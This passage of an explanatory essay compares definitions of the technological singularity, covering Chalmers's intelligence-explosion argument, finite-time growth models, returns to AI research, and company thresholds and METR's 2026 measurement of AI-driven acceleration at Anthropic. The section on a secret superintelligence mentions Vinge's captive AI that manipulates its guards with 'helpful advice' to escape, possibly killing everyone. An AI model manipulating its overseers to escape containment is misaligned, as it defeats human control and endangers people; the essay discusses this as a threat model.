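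The perceptual definition clearly keeps only one of Eden's three features, acceleration. It makes superintelligence optional and doesn't require a discontinuity. Eden allows the turning point to last anything from hours to decades, so a period can qualify as one. But progress could speed up undeniably while following a curve that forecasters had published years before. The moment when denial becomes unreasonable marks a change in what people know, and it need not coincide with a discontinuity in history.

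Eden's treatment of the physicist Eric Chaisson suggests that Eden would not count a definition requiring neither discontinuity nor superintelligence as a definition of the singularity. Chaisson traces the evolution of galaxies, living things and machines with a single quantity, the rate at which energy flows through each unit of a system's mass. He accepts both acceleration and the emergence of superintelligence, but thinks this step is no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones. Eden presents this view as a powerful argument against singularity hypotheses, even though Chaisson rejects only the discontinuity.

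### Three test cases

Imaginary cases can help distinguish superhuman intelligence from visible acceleration. They can also distinguish requiring only that a superhuman mind exist from also requiring that an intelligence explosion produce it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers requires the explosion and says that greater-than-human intelligence by itself "falls short of a full singularity".

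Suppose first that a laboratory's AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, until the laboratory has a superintelligence. The laboratory tells nobody and releases nothing.

In another scenario, companies run many thousands of AI systems, each about as capable as a good human researcher. Discoveries come weekly at first, then daily. The systems become cheaper and take on more kinds of work at an accelerating rate, but none of them is smarter than the best humans.

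In a third scenario, engineers build a superintelligence in one unexpected step and announce it. Neither they nor the machine can find a way to build a better one, and AI stops improving.

| Case | If a superhuman mind is enough | If an intelligence explosion is necessary | Under the perceptual definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret superintelligence | Singularity | Singularity | No singularity while the secret lasts |
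| Flood of discoveries from human-level systems | No singularity | No singularity | Singularity |
| Superintelligence that stops improving | Singularity | No singularity | No singularity |

**The secret machine.** Under the perceptual definition, a superhuman AI kept secret would not count as a singularity. Vinge's followers would find this absurd, because the most important invention in history would already exist and would fail to count only because people didn't know about it. A defender can reply that a new virus in a laboratory freezer is not yet an epidemic. That reply is fair while the machine is contained, but it might escape. Vinge imagined a captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards. In one week of their time, it would have about 19,000 years to devise "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Chalmers also expects an intelligence explosion to have effects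 outside the laboratory, though he mentions sudden death as one way outsiders might experience it. If the machine killed everyone before anyone outside knew it existed, the perceptual definition would imply that no singularity had occurred, which hardly anyone would accept.

**The flood of discoveries.** The perceptual definition counts this case as a singularity, as people living through it probably would, but Vinge and Yampolskiy would disagree. Their position is harder to defend than it looks, because a large enough group of human-level systems may itself be a superhuman mind. One of Vinge's own routes to the singularity is a computer network that "wakes up". Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which means working about 160 million times as fast as they did. He thinks it would be as far beyond us as we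 are beyond a dog, if not a mouse, though he concedes that greater speed is hard to distinguish from greater intelligence. As human-level systems become faster and better coordinated, it becomes less clear that nothing superhuman is present.

A superhuman AI that never improves further meets one of the two criteria in Vinge's essay but not the other. Vinge first calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, but later says the essence is the "intellectual runaway", which is absent here. The perceptual definition excludes this case because one jump followed by a standstill is not a period of accelerating AI progress, even if the machine then transforms medicine and physics. That seems wrong to anyone who shares Thorstad's concern with who or what decides our fate, since people could lose control of their government to the machine even if it could not build a successor. A defender of the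 definition could count progress in science as well as in AI, but that would widen the definition considerably.

### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

In practice most writers expect superintelligence and visible acceleration to come together, and the main reason is the argument that Chalmers built from Good's few lines. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
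3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Every step of his argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a successful ban or a lack of interest.

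Chalmers's equivalence premise is that there will be AI. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human-level intelligence, people who plan ahead should be able to do it much faster.

Some philosophers object that the mind does not work like a computer program. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a conventional computer, so engineers could copy whatever other processes the brain uses. He thinks the evidence is against the brain using nonphysical processes that nobody could emulate, but does not regard the matter as entirely settled. Others, such as John Searle, object that a perfect imitation of intelligent behaviour might have no understanding behind it. Chalmers sets this aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system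 with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a subtler weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may evolve on only one planet in a billion billion, but anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about the difficulty. For this reason, Chalmers rested the premise mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

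**The extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+.** People usually improve a technology soon after they invent it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

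A critic can argue that humans are already at a peak of possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds both unlikely, and either would be a remarkable coincidence. A harder problem for his argument is that brain emulation, his main support for the equivalence premise, is not clearly extendible, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. He therefore adds that emulated researchers running on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method.

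The **amplification premise** is that AI+ will lead to AI++. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the nth successor has 1.1ⁿ times the intelligence of the first machine. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, the series reaches it in 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

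The most serious objection is diminishing returns. Suppose the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if the improvements continue forever, intelligence rises by no more than about 21 per cent in total, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that shrinking increases of this kind make Chalmers's argument unsound. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum size for every step. This addresses the logical objection but leaves open whether real machines would keep taking steps of that size. He thinks small differences in ability often have large effects on what people design, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person but helped to create the computer. Researchers still dispute the returns to AI research, as Noahpinion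 recounts.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that shows how much the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on proportionality. A teacher better than any existing one could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, producing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit them. A defender of the original argument has to explain why designing machines is different.

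Chalmers also considers whether machines that keep improving at one ability would also improve at the abilities people care about. They might become ever better at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace. He expects enough abilities to improve together for the intelligence explosion to be interesting, but calls the extent to which they would do so an open question.

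Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines might choose not to build the next system. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was that human life might end before the singularity arrived. Chalmers's argument excluded such obstacles, which he called defeaters, from the start. Prinz's point therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does make the conclusion less useful as a forecast.

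Even if all the premises are true, progress might not visibly accelerate. If each of the 49 generations took a year, superintelligence would arrive within decades, as Chalmers says, but intelligence would grow at a steady 10 per cent a year. The yearly gains would get larger, but the doubling time would stay the same. For the generations to get shorter and shorter, Chalmers must also assume that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

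Acceleration could also come without superintelligence. Chalmers accepts that if returns diminished, a limited rise in intelligence and a large rise in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He adds that a system below human level might in principle start the loop if it could improve itself or design better systems. In that case, people could see AI progress accelerating well before any machine matched human intelligence.

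## The singularity as infinite growth in finite time

Chalmers set aside a very strict sense of the singularity, in which intelligence becomes infinite, but this sense is the easiest to state exactly. A quantity I, such as computing speed or some measure of machine intelligence, has a finite-time singularity at date T if it is finite at every moment before T and grows beyond any finite limit as T approaches. Whether a quantity meets this definition depends only on the equation it follows, not on observers or superhuman minds.

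Exponential growth does not produce a singularity in this sense, because an exponential has a finite value on every date. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, notes that mathematicians use "singularity" when a growth rate goes to infinity, whereas an exponential's growth rate stays constant.

### A formula for the date of infinity

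In exponential growth, dI/dt = kI. Suppose instead that

dI/dt = kI^(1+e), with e greater than zero.

Dividing by I shows that the proportional growth rate is now kI^e, which rises as I rises. To find out when I becomes infinite, put everything that involves I on one side:

I^(−1−e) dI = k dt

Integrating from the start, when I has the value I₀, gives

I₀^(−e) − I^(−e) = ekt

As I grows, I^(−e) shrinks towards zero. It reaches zero, and I becomes infinite, at

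T = 1/(e × k × I₀^e)

Since kI₀^e is the initial growth rate, T = 1/(e × initial growth rate). With e = 1 and initial growth of 10 per cent a year, the curve reaches infinity at year 10. The table compares this curve with a plain exponential that starts at the same rate.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
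| 9.99 | 2.7 | 1,000 |

The hyperbola's first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10. A smaller e delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. If e is 0.1 and growth again starts at 10 per cent, the hyperbola reaches infinity at year 100.

However, growth can accelerate forever in the strong sense, with ever-shorter doubling times, without becoming infinite in finite time. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time has no limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) includes a case of this type, in which the growth rate of AI rises only with the logarithm of its level. The result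 is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil claims for many technologies.

### Weak and strong singularities

Kendiukhov, an economist at the Humboldt University of Berlin, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because the weak one depends on how people measure intelligence and compare machines with humans. If the measure goes to infinity, it passes any threshold people might propose, so they don't have to agree on one.

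The choice of scale also matters less than it did for acceleration, which can appear when progress is measured in points but not when it is measured in doublings. A quantity that becomes infinite at T has doubled infinitely many times by then, so both scales give the same date. Scales with a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, are an exception.

In Kendiukhov's model, AI improves exponentially while people are the engineers, because its growth rate is proportional to human intelligence, which is constant. Once AI matches its engineers, it takes over their work, so its growth rate becomes proportional to its own level, and e becomes 1. As an illustration, he measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. AI would then catch up after about ten years, which is the weak singularity, and the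 strong one would follow about two years later. Starting from 2019, AI would reach infinity around 2030.

He rightly regards this date as a lower bound, because a processor as fast as a brain is not automatically as intelligent as one. An error in the size of the human lead has little effect on the date. If people started 1,000 times ahead, it would move by only five years, because the first stage is exponential. An error in e matters much more, since if e were zero there would be no such date.

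Random fluctuations can also make the date useless. Kendiukhov simulated the second stage with noise added. The curve blew up after 25 periods without noise, but with noise some runs blew up after about 26 periods, others after 85 or 180, and some did not blow up within the 200 periods simulated. He also found that strong fluctuations make a hyperbola look like an exponential, so someone tracking a noisy measure of AI could see only steady growth even when the measure is heading for a blow-up.

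### Why an exponential always seems about to take off

The writer Kevin Kelly objected to Kurzweil's use of exponential curves in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay for The Technium, his online book in progress. If something grows exponentially, he argued, the point at which it appears to rise to infinity is always "just about now". The algebra supports him. If a quantity doubles every d years, then

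I(s + t) = I(s) × 2^(t/d)

The curve ahead therefore has the same shape at every date s, which is why it has no real "knee". Observers in 1900 and 2000 would each see a flat past and a steep climb ahead, and neither would be closer to a singular date.

Kelly made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, which shows major events coming faster and faster over millions of years. The chart has logarithmic scales on both axes and measures time backwards from the present. The present is infinitely far along such an axis, so a straight line always heads towards it. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present. According to the version of the essay in Veneer Magazine, when the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the chart suggested that the singularity was happening now.

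Kelly's argument doesn't apply to a hyperbola because all observers can calculate the same date for the singularity. When e = 1, the doubling time is always half the time remaining. In the example above, an observer at year 0 sees a doubling time of five years, so ten years remain. At year 5 the doubling time is two and a half years, so five years remain, and at year 9 it is six months, so one year remains. All three observers calculate that the singularity will occur in year 10. If they applied the same rule to an exponential that doubles every seven years, they would always place the singularity 14 years ahead.

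Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past but has finite density, and not a point of infinity. This avoids Kelly's objection but gives up the exact date, since how hard it is to see ahead is a matter of degree. In a much later exchange with a reader, Kelly conceded that the older idea of the singularity had concerned a phase transition, not exponentials, and that he too had conflated the two.

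### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to read a singular date off real data concerned people, not machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, supposed that creatures able to communicate might do the opposite, because more people can cooperate to overcome more hazards. They let the growth rate rise with a power of the population, which is the blow-up equation, and chose the values that fitted best:

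N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so the fit is almost exactly the hyperbola in the table. Population becomes infinite when t is 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, too wide to justify naming an exact day.

The formula described the past closely, with a typical error of 7 per cent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. But it also gives an absurd result for the distant past, placing the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

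For 2020, the formula gives a world population of 179 billion divided by 6.87^0.99, or about 27 billion. The actual population was about 7.8 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives roughly 1.7 trillion, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

World population kept up with the formula for about a quarter of a century after its growth rate began to fall. To follow the formula, population had to grow by 1.7 per cent a year in 1970, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2 per cent in the late 1960s and then fell, and Kendiukhov therefore dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to about 1970. But rapid growth after the Second World War had already put the total ahead of the formula, and it stayed ahead until the 1990s. In 1987 Umpleby published a check in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead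 of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. By 2000 the formula gave 6.9 billion, while the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

Population growth departed from the model's curve in 1970 because couples began to have fewer children, not because of hunger. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its neglect of finite resources, but that would explain only why population could not have followed the curve to the end. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people invent more technology, and technology feeds more people, because output per person stays at subsistence level. This feedback ended once families used their extra output to live better and invest more in each child, because better technology then no longer produced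 more people. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for families of just over two children, though they expected this to take deliberate and extraordinarily difficult control.

### Returns to software research

For AI, e depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a scenario in which AI systems take over all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

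In their simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the doublings instead need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

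Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to software research, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. If software S is proportional to R^r, where R is total effort to date, and effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, then dS/dt is proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), so e in the blow-up formula is 1 − 1/r.

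| r | e | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Infinity, if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 119% | Never |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | Never |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 82% | After 5.6 months |
| 2.4 | 0.58 | 67% | After 3 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 59% | After 2.5 months |

The best-studied field is computer vision, for which Eth and Davidson report a median estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Progress would fizzle at the low end of that range and explode within months at the high end. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for solvers for logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for improvements that these figures don't include, such as refinements made after a model's main training. Their best guess is about 1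 to 4, with high uncertainty.

The main weakness in this evidence is that computing power grew throughout the years it covers. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments that new chips made possible, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can substitute for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These arguments make an r above 1 plausible with fixed hardware, but nobody has measured r under those conditions.

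### Whether diminishing returns rule it out

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. One of his reasons, as Riley Harris explains in a summary of the paper, is that the easy discoveries come first. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by adding large amounts of money and many researchers, and by one estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings a proportional gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

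The chip example shows that returns to research diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to stop a feedback loop. Research productivity can fall eighteen-fold while r stays far above 1, because r compares the growth of output with the growth of effort. Eth and Davidson estimate that r for computer hardware has historically been about 7, though they warn that this may be too high. Thorstad's case doesn't depend on returns diminishing fast enough to stop the loop. He offers diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt and asks supporters for an argument strong enough to outweigh them all.

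Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have replied to Thorstad and other critics. They distinguish a weaker version of the hypothesis from the strong one and argue that the weaker version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also use estimates of r from machine learning to argue that the strong growth assumptions are plausible, and they model the conditions for such growth.

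Their default assumption is that doubling effective computing power doubles research effort. One critic objected that a thousand copies of the same researcher would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people. If research effort grows only as S^γ, with γ below 1, an explosion requires r × γ to exceed 1. With r at 1.4, γ must be above about 0.71, so fairly modest losses from duplication would prevent an explosion.

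Thorstad's objection to Chalmers also applies to the blow-up formula. Chalmers's argument needs extra intelligence to bring large gains in design ability at every step, but his example of Turing shows at most that it did so at one point in history. An estimate of r from the past decade likewise describes only one stretch of the curve, and growth reaches infinity only if e stays above zero along the whole curve.

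### The case for saturation

Many things that begin by growing exponentially end up following an S-shaped curve. The standard equation for such a curve is the logistic, dX/dt = rX(K − X), where r is now a constant and K is a ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential while X is small, fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows toward zero as X approaches K.

Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural process with an exponential pattern eventually turns out to be logistic. He adds that once an S-curve has visibly fallen behind the matching exponential, it can grow only about tenfold more. This follows from the logistic equation, in which a curve at 10 per cent of its ceiling is 10 per cent below the exponential. Before that point, the ceiling is very hard to estimate from the data.

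Jin, Ni and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025). They model the history of AI as the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm since the 1950s, and fit it to the cumulative number of famous AI systems up to 2023. In their model, the third wave, based on deep learning, grows fastest in about 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to the number of AI papers gives similar dates. They conclude that the singularity is unlikely to arrive in the foreseeable future.

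The fit is excellent, with an R² of 0.9996 (1 would be perfect) compared with 0.945 for a single exponential. But Jin and colleagues also fitted a log-periodic power law, a formula physicists use for growth that builds up to a critical date, and its R² was 0.9995. The data therefore fit a curve that levels off and one that builds to a crisis about equally well. The 2024 turning point also falls just after the last data point, so the slowdown is a prediction of the model and does not appear in the data.

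Jin and colleagues' count of famous systems doesn't measure how capable each one is, and the number of papers could level off while the machines kept improving. Even by their own figures, the three waves have ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. If a fourth wave were larger still, the total would keep accelerating even though every wave saturated. Kurzweil expects this pattern, in which each technology runs out of potential and a new one takes over.

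### What infinity can tell us

An equation either meets the strict definition or doesn't, and if it does, the equation and its starting values determine T. By contrast, critics can ask who the observers are in the perceptual definition and how anyone measures intelligence for a superhuman threshold.

No physical quantity becomes infinite. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to cross a computer, that only finitely many programs could run on a given stock of chips, and that r must therefore eventually fall to zero. In the ten-year example, I is only about 316 million times its starting value one second before the end, and all further growth has to happen in the final second. A real quantity must stop following the curve before the ten years are up. Some economists have concluded that a plausible model should never produce infinite knowledge in finite time, and choose their equations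 to prevent it. Sandberg objects that a model can be accurate for a long time before it stops applying, as the population formula was.

Following the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, he takes a singularity in a model as a sign that one pattern of growth will give way to another. World population partly supports this view. The hyperbola correctly implied that growth could not continue as before, but the change began more than half a century before the predicted date, as families became smaller.

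This reading also brings back the ambiguity that defining the singularity as infinite growth was supposed to remove. If the singularity is the moment when real growth leaves the curve, somebody has to decide how large a departure counts. For population, the date also depends on whether one uses the growth rate or the total. Kendiukhov accepts a version of this difficulty, writing that a finite explosion could have much the same effects as an infinite one, but that growth equations cannot be used to determine how large it must be to change the world.

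## The singularity as a threshold in the speed of research or economic growth

An exact definition of the singularity that doesn't involve an infinity needs a numerical threshold. For example, the singularity might begin when AI research runs at twice its former pace, or when the world economy grows by 30 per cent a year. The world could cross such a threshold without anyone noticing. Some of the best-known thresholds come from the safety policies of AI companies. The companies don't call these thresholds "the singularity", but the thresholds concern the feedback from AI to AI research that many writers expect to produce a singularity.

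### Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's factor of five

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's safeguards to what its Claude models can do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the policy's thresholds as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risk, explains this as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic would not cross the threshold if it doubled its pace only by hiring more people.

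In the 2024 edition of the policy, Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of progress in one therefore meant growth of 35 × 35, or more than 1,000-fold, in a single year. Either observed or projected growth could meet this threshold.

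OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Only the "Critical" level specifies a speed. A model reaches it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by causing a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months, so one unusually fast release would not count. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3.

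OpenAI's upper threshold is therefore a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's is twofold. A company that tripled its pace with AI would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Another approach is to measure who does the research. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use the term "Handoff" for the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents. They consider it complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of that work. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work and made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

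The share of work that AI does can rise without research getting faster, so estimating the speed-up from it requires further assumptions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked through an example. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has increased their output of code eightfold. If coding and other work combine according to a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model of production, researchers become 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job, in which case the eightfold increase is exaggerated. Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the speed-up of research as a whole if experiments still had to wait for chips.

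### Time horizons and Epoch's index

A claim that progress has doubled in speed needs a measure of progress. The two most widely cited measures are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

To find a model's time horizon, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then lets the model try them and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

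P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon. The exponent b determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply a b of roughly 0.6. Both horizons measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, and the model may finish much sooner.

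METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After it revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates showed much faster growth, and the post *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicted that this pace would be temporary. Developers had been quickly increasing the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and that share cannot keep growing at the same rate.

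METR's chart of horizons stopped in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, because the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the model. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated its 50 per cent horizon at around 40 hours, although the longest task took 30. He thought the 80 per cent horizon would be a better test. A result of about six hours would mean that six months of progress had taken two months, but he considered it too early to tell. The published chart put the 80 per cent horizon at about four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that a different statistical model predicted success on the tasks better than the baseline method.

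The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it does not run out when models master one of them. Epoch gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. The formula determines only differences in capability, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale was set by the freezing and boiling points of water. A model that scored 300 would therefore not be twice as capable as one that scored 150. Comparing rates of increase in the index is safer, because the ratio of two rates doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

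The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb relating the two measures, in which every five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, a pace at which the horizon would double three times a year, growing eightfold.

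Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and tested how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch separately estimated that the best score on the index had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before.

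### Why one fast year is ambiguous

If the speed of progress doubles again, from 15 index points a year to 30, the index might keep gaining 30 points a year, or the yearly gain might keep doubling. In the invented figures below, the index starts at 160.

| Years since the change | No change (15 a year) | One change of slope (30 a year) | Rate keeps doubling (30, 60, 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
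| 1 | 175 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 190 | 220 | 250 |
| 3 | 205 | 250 | 370 |

After one year, the last two columns both show two years of progress, so both cross Anthropic's threshold. Only the last column shows acceleration in the strong sense, and the difference becomes clear in the second year. Measurements every few months could reveal it earlier, but developers release few models in that time, and one unusually good or bad model can change the slope considerably.

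By Naam's rule of thumb, three years at 30 points a year would mean 18 doublings of the time horizon, and the last column would mean 42. The second figure isn't realistic, since 42 doublings of even one minute come to more than eight million years, but the gap between the two illustrates how hard it is to predict the third year from the first.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Late in 2026, METR carried out the most detailed outside study so far of whether an AI company had reached such a threshold. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to extracts reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

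For its main published measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it used newer data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

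Accounts of the report give different ranges and starting dates because METR made several comparisons. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a statistical estimate for the index alone. METR's staff also judged overall that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and "would not be surprised" by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This second range is the staff's opinion, though some readers, including thezvi, treat it as a confidence interval. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote another comparison that expresses the same doubling as an amount of progress, with the past year's progress on benchmarks equal to that of October 2023 to October 2025.

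METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. But the public version omits much of METR's reasoning for the 80 per cent figure.

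On a strict reading, Anthropic's threshold requires AI to produce two years of progress in one, and METR's central estimates fall slightly short of that. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If AI instead accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, the result is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy less strictly and thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold. The uncertainty in the estimates is much larger than the difference between these readings.

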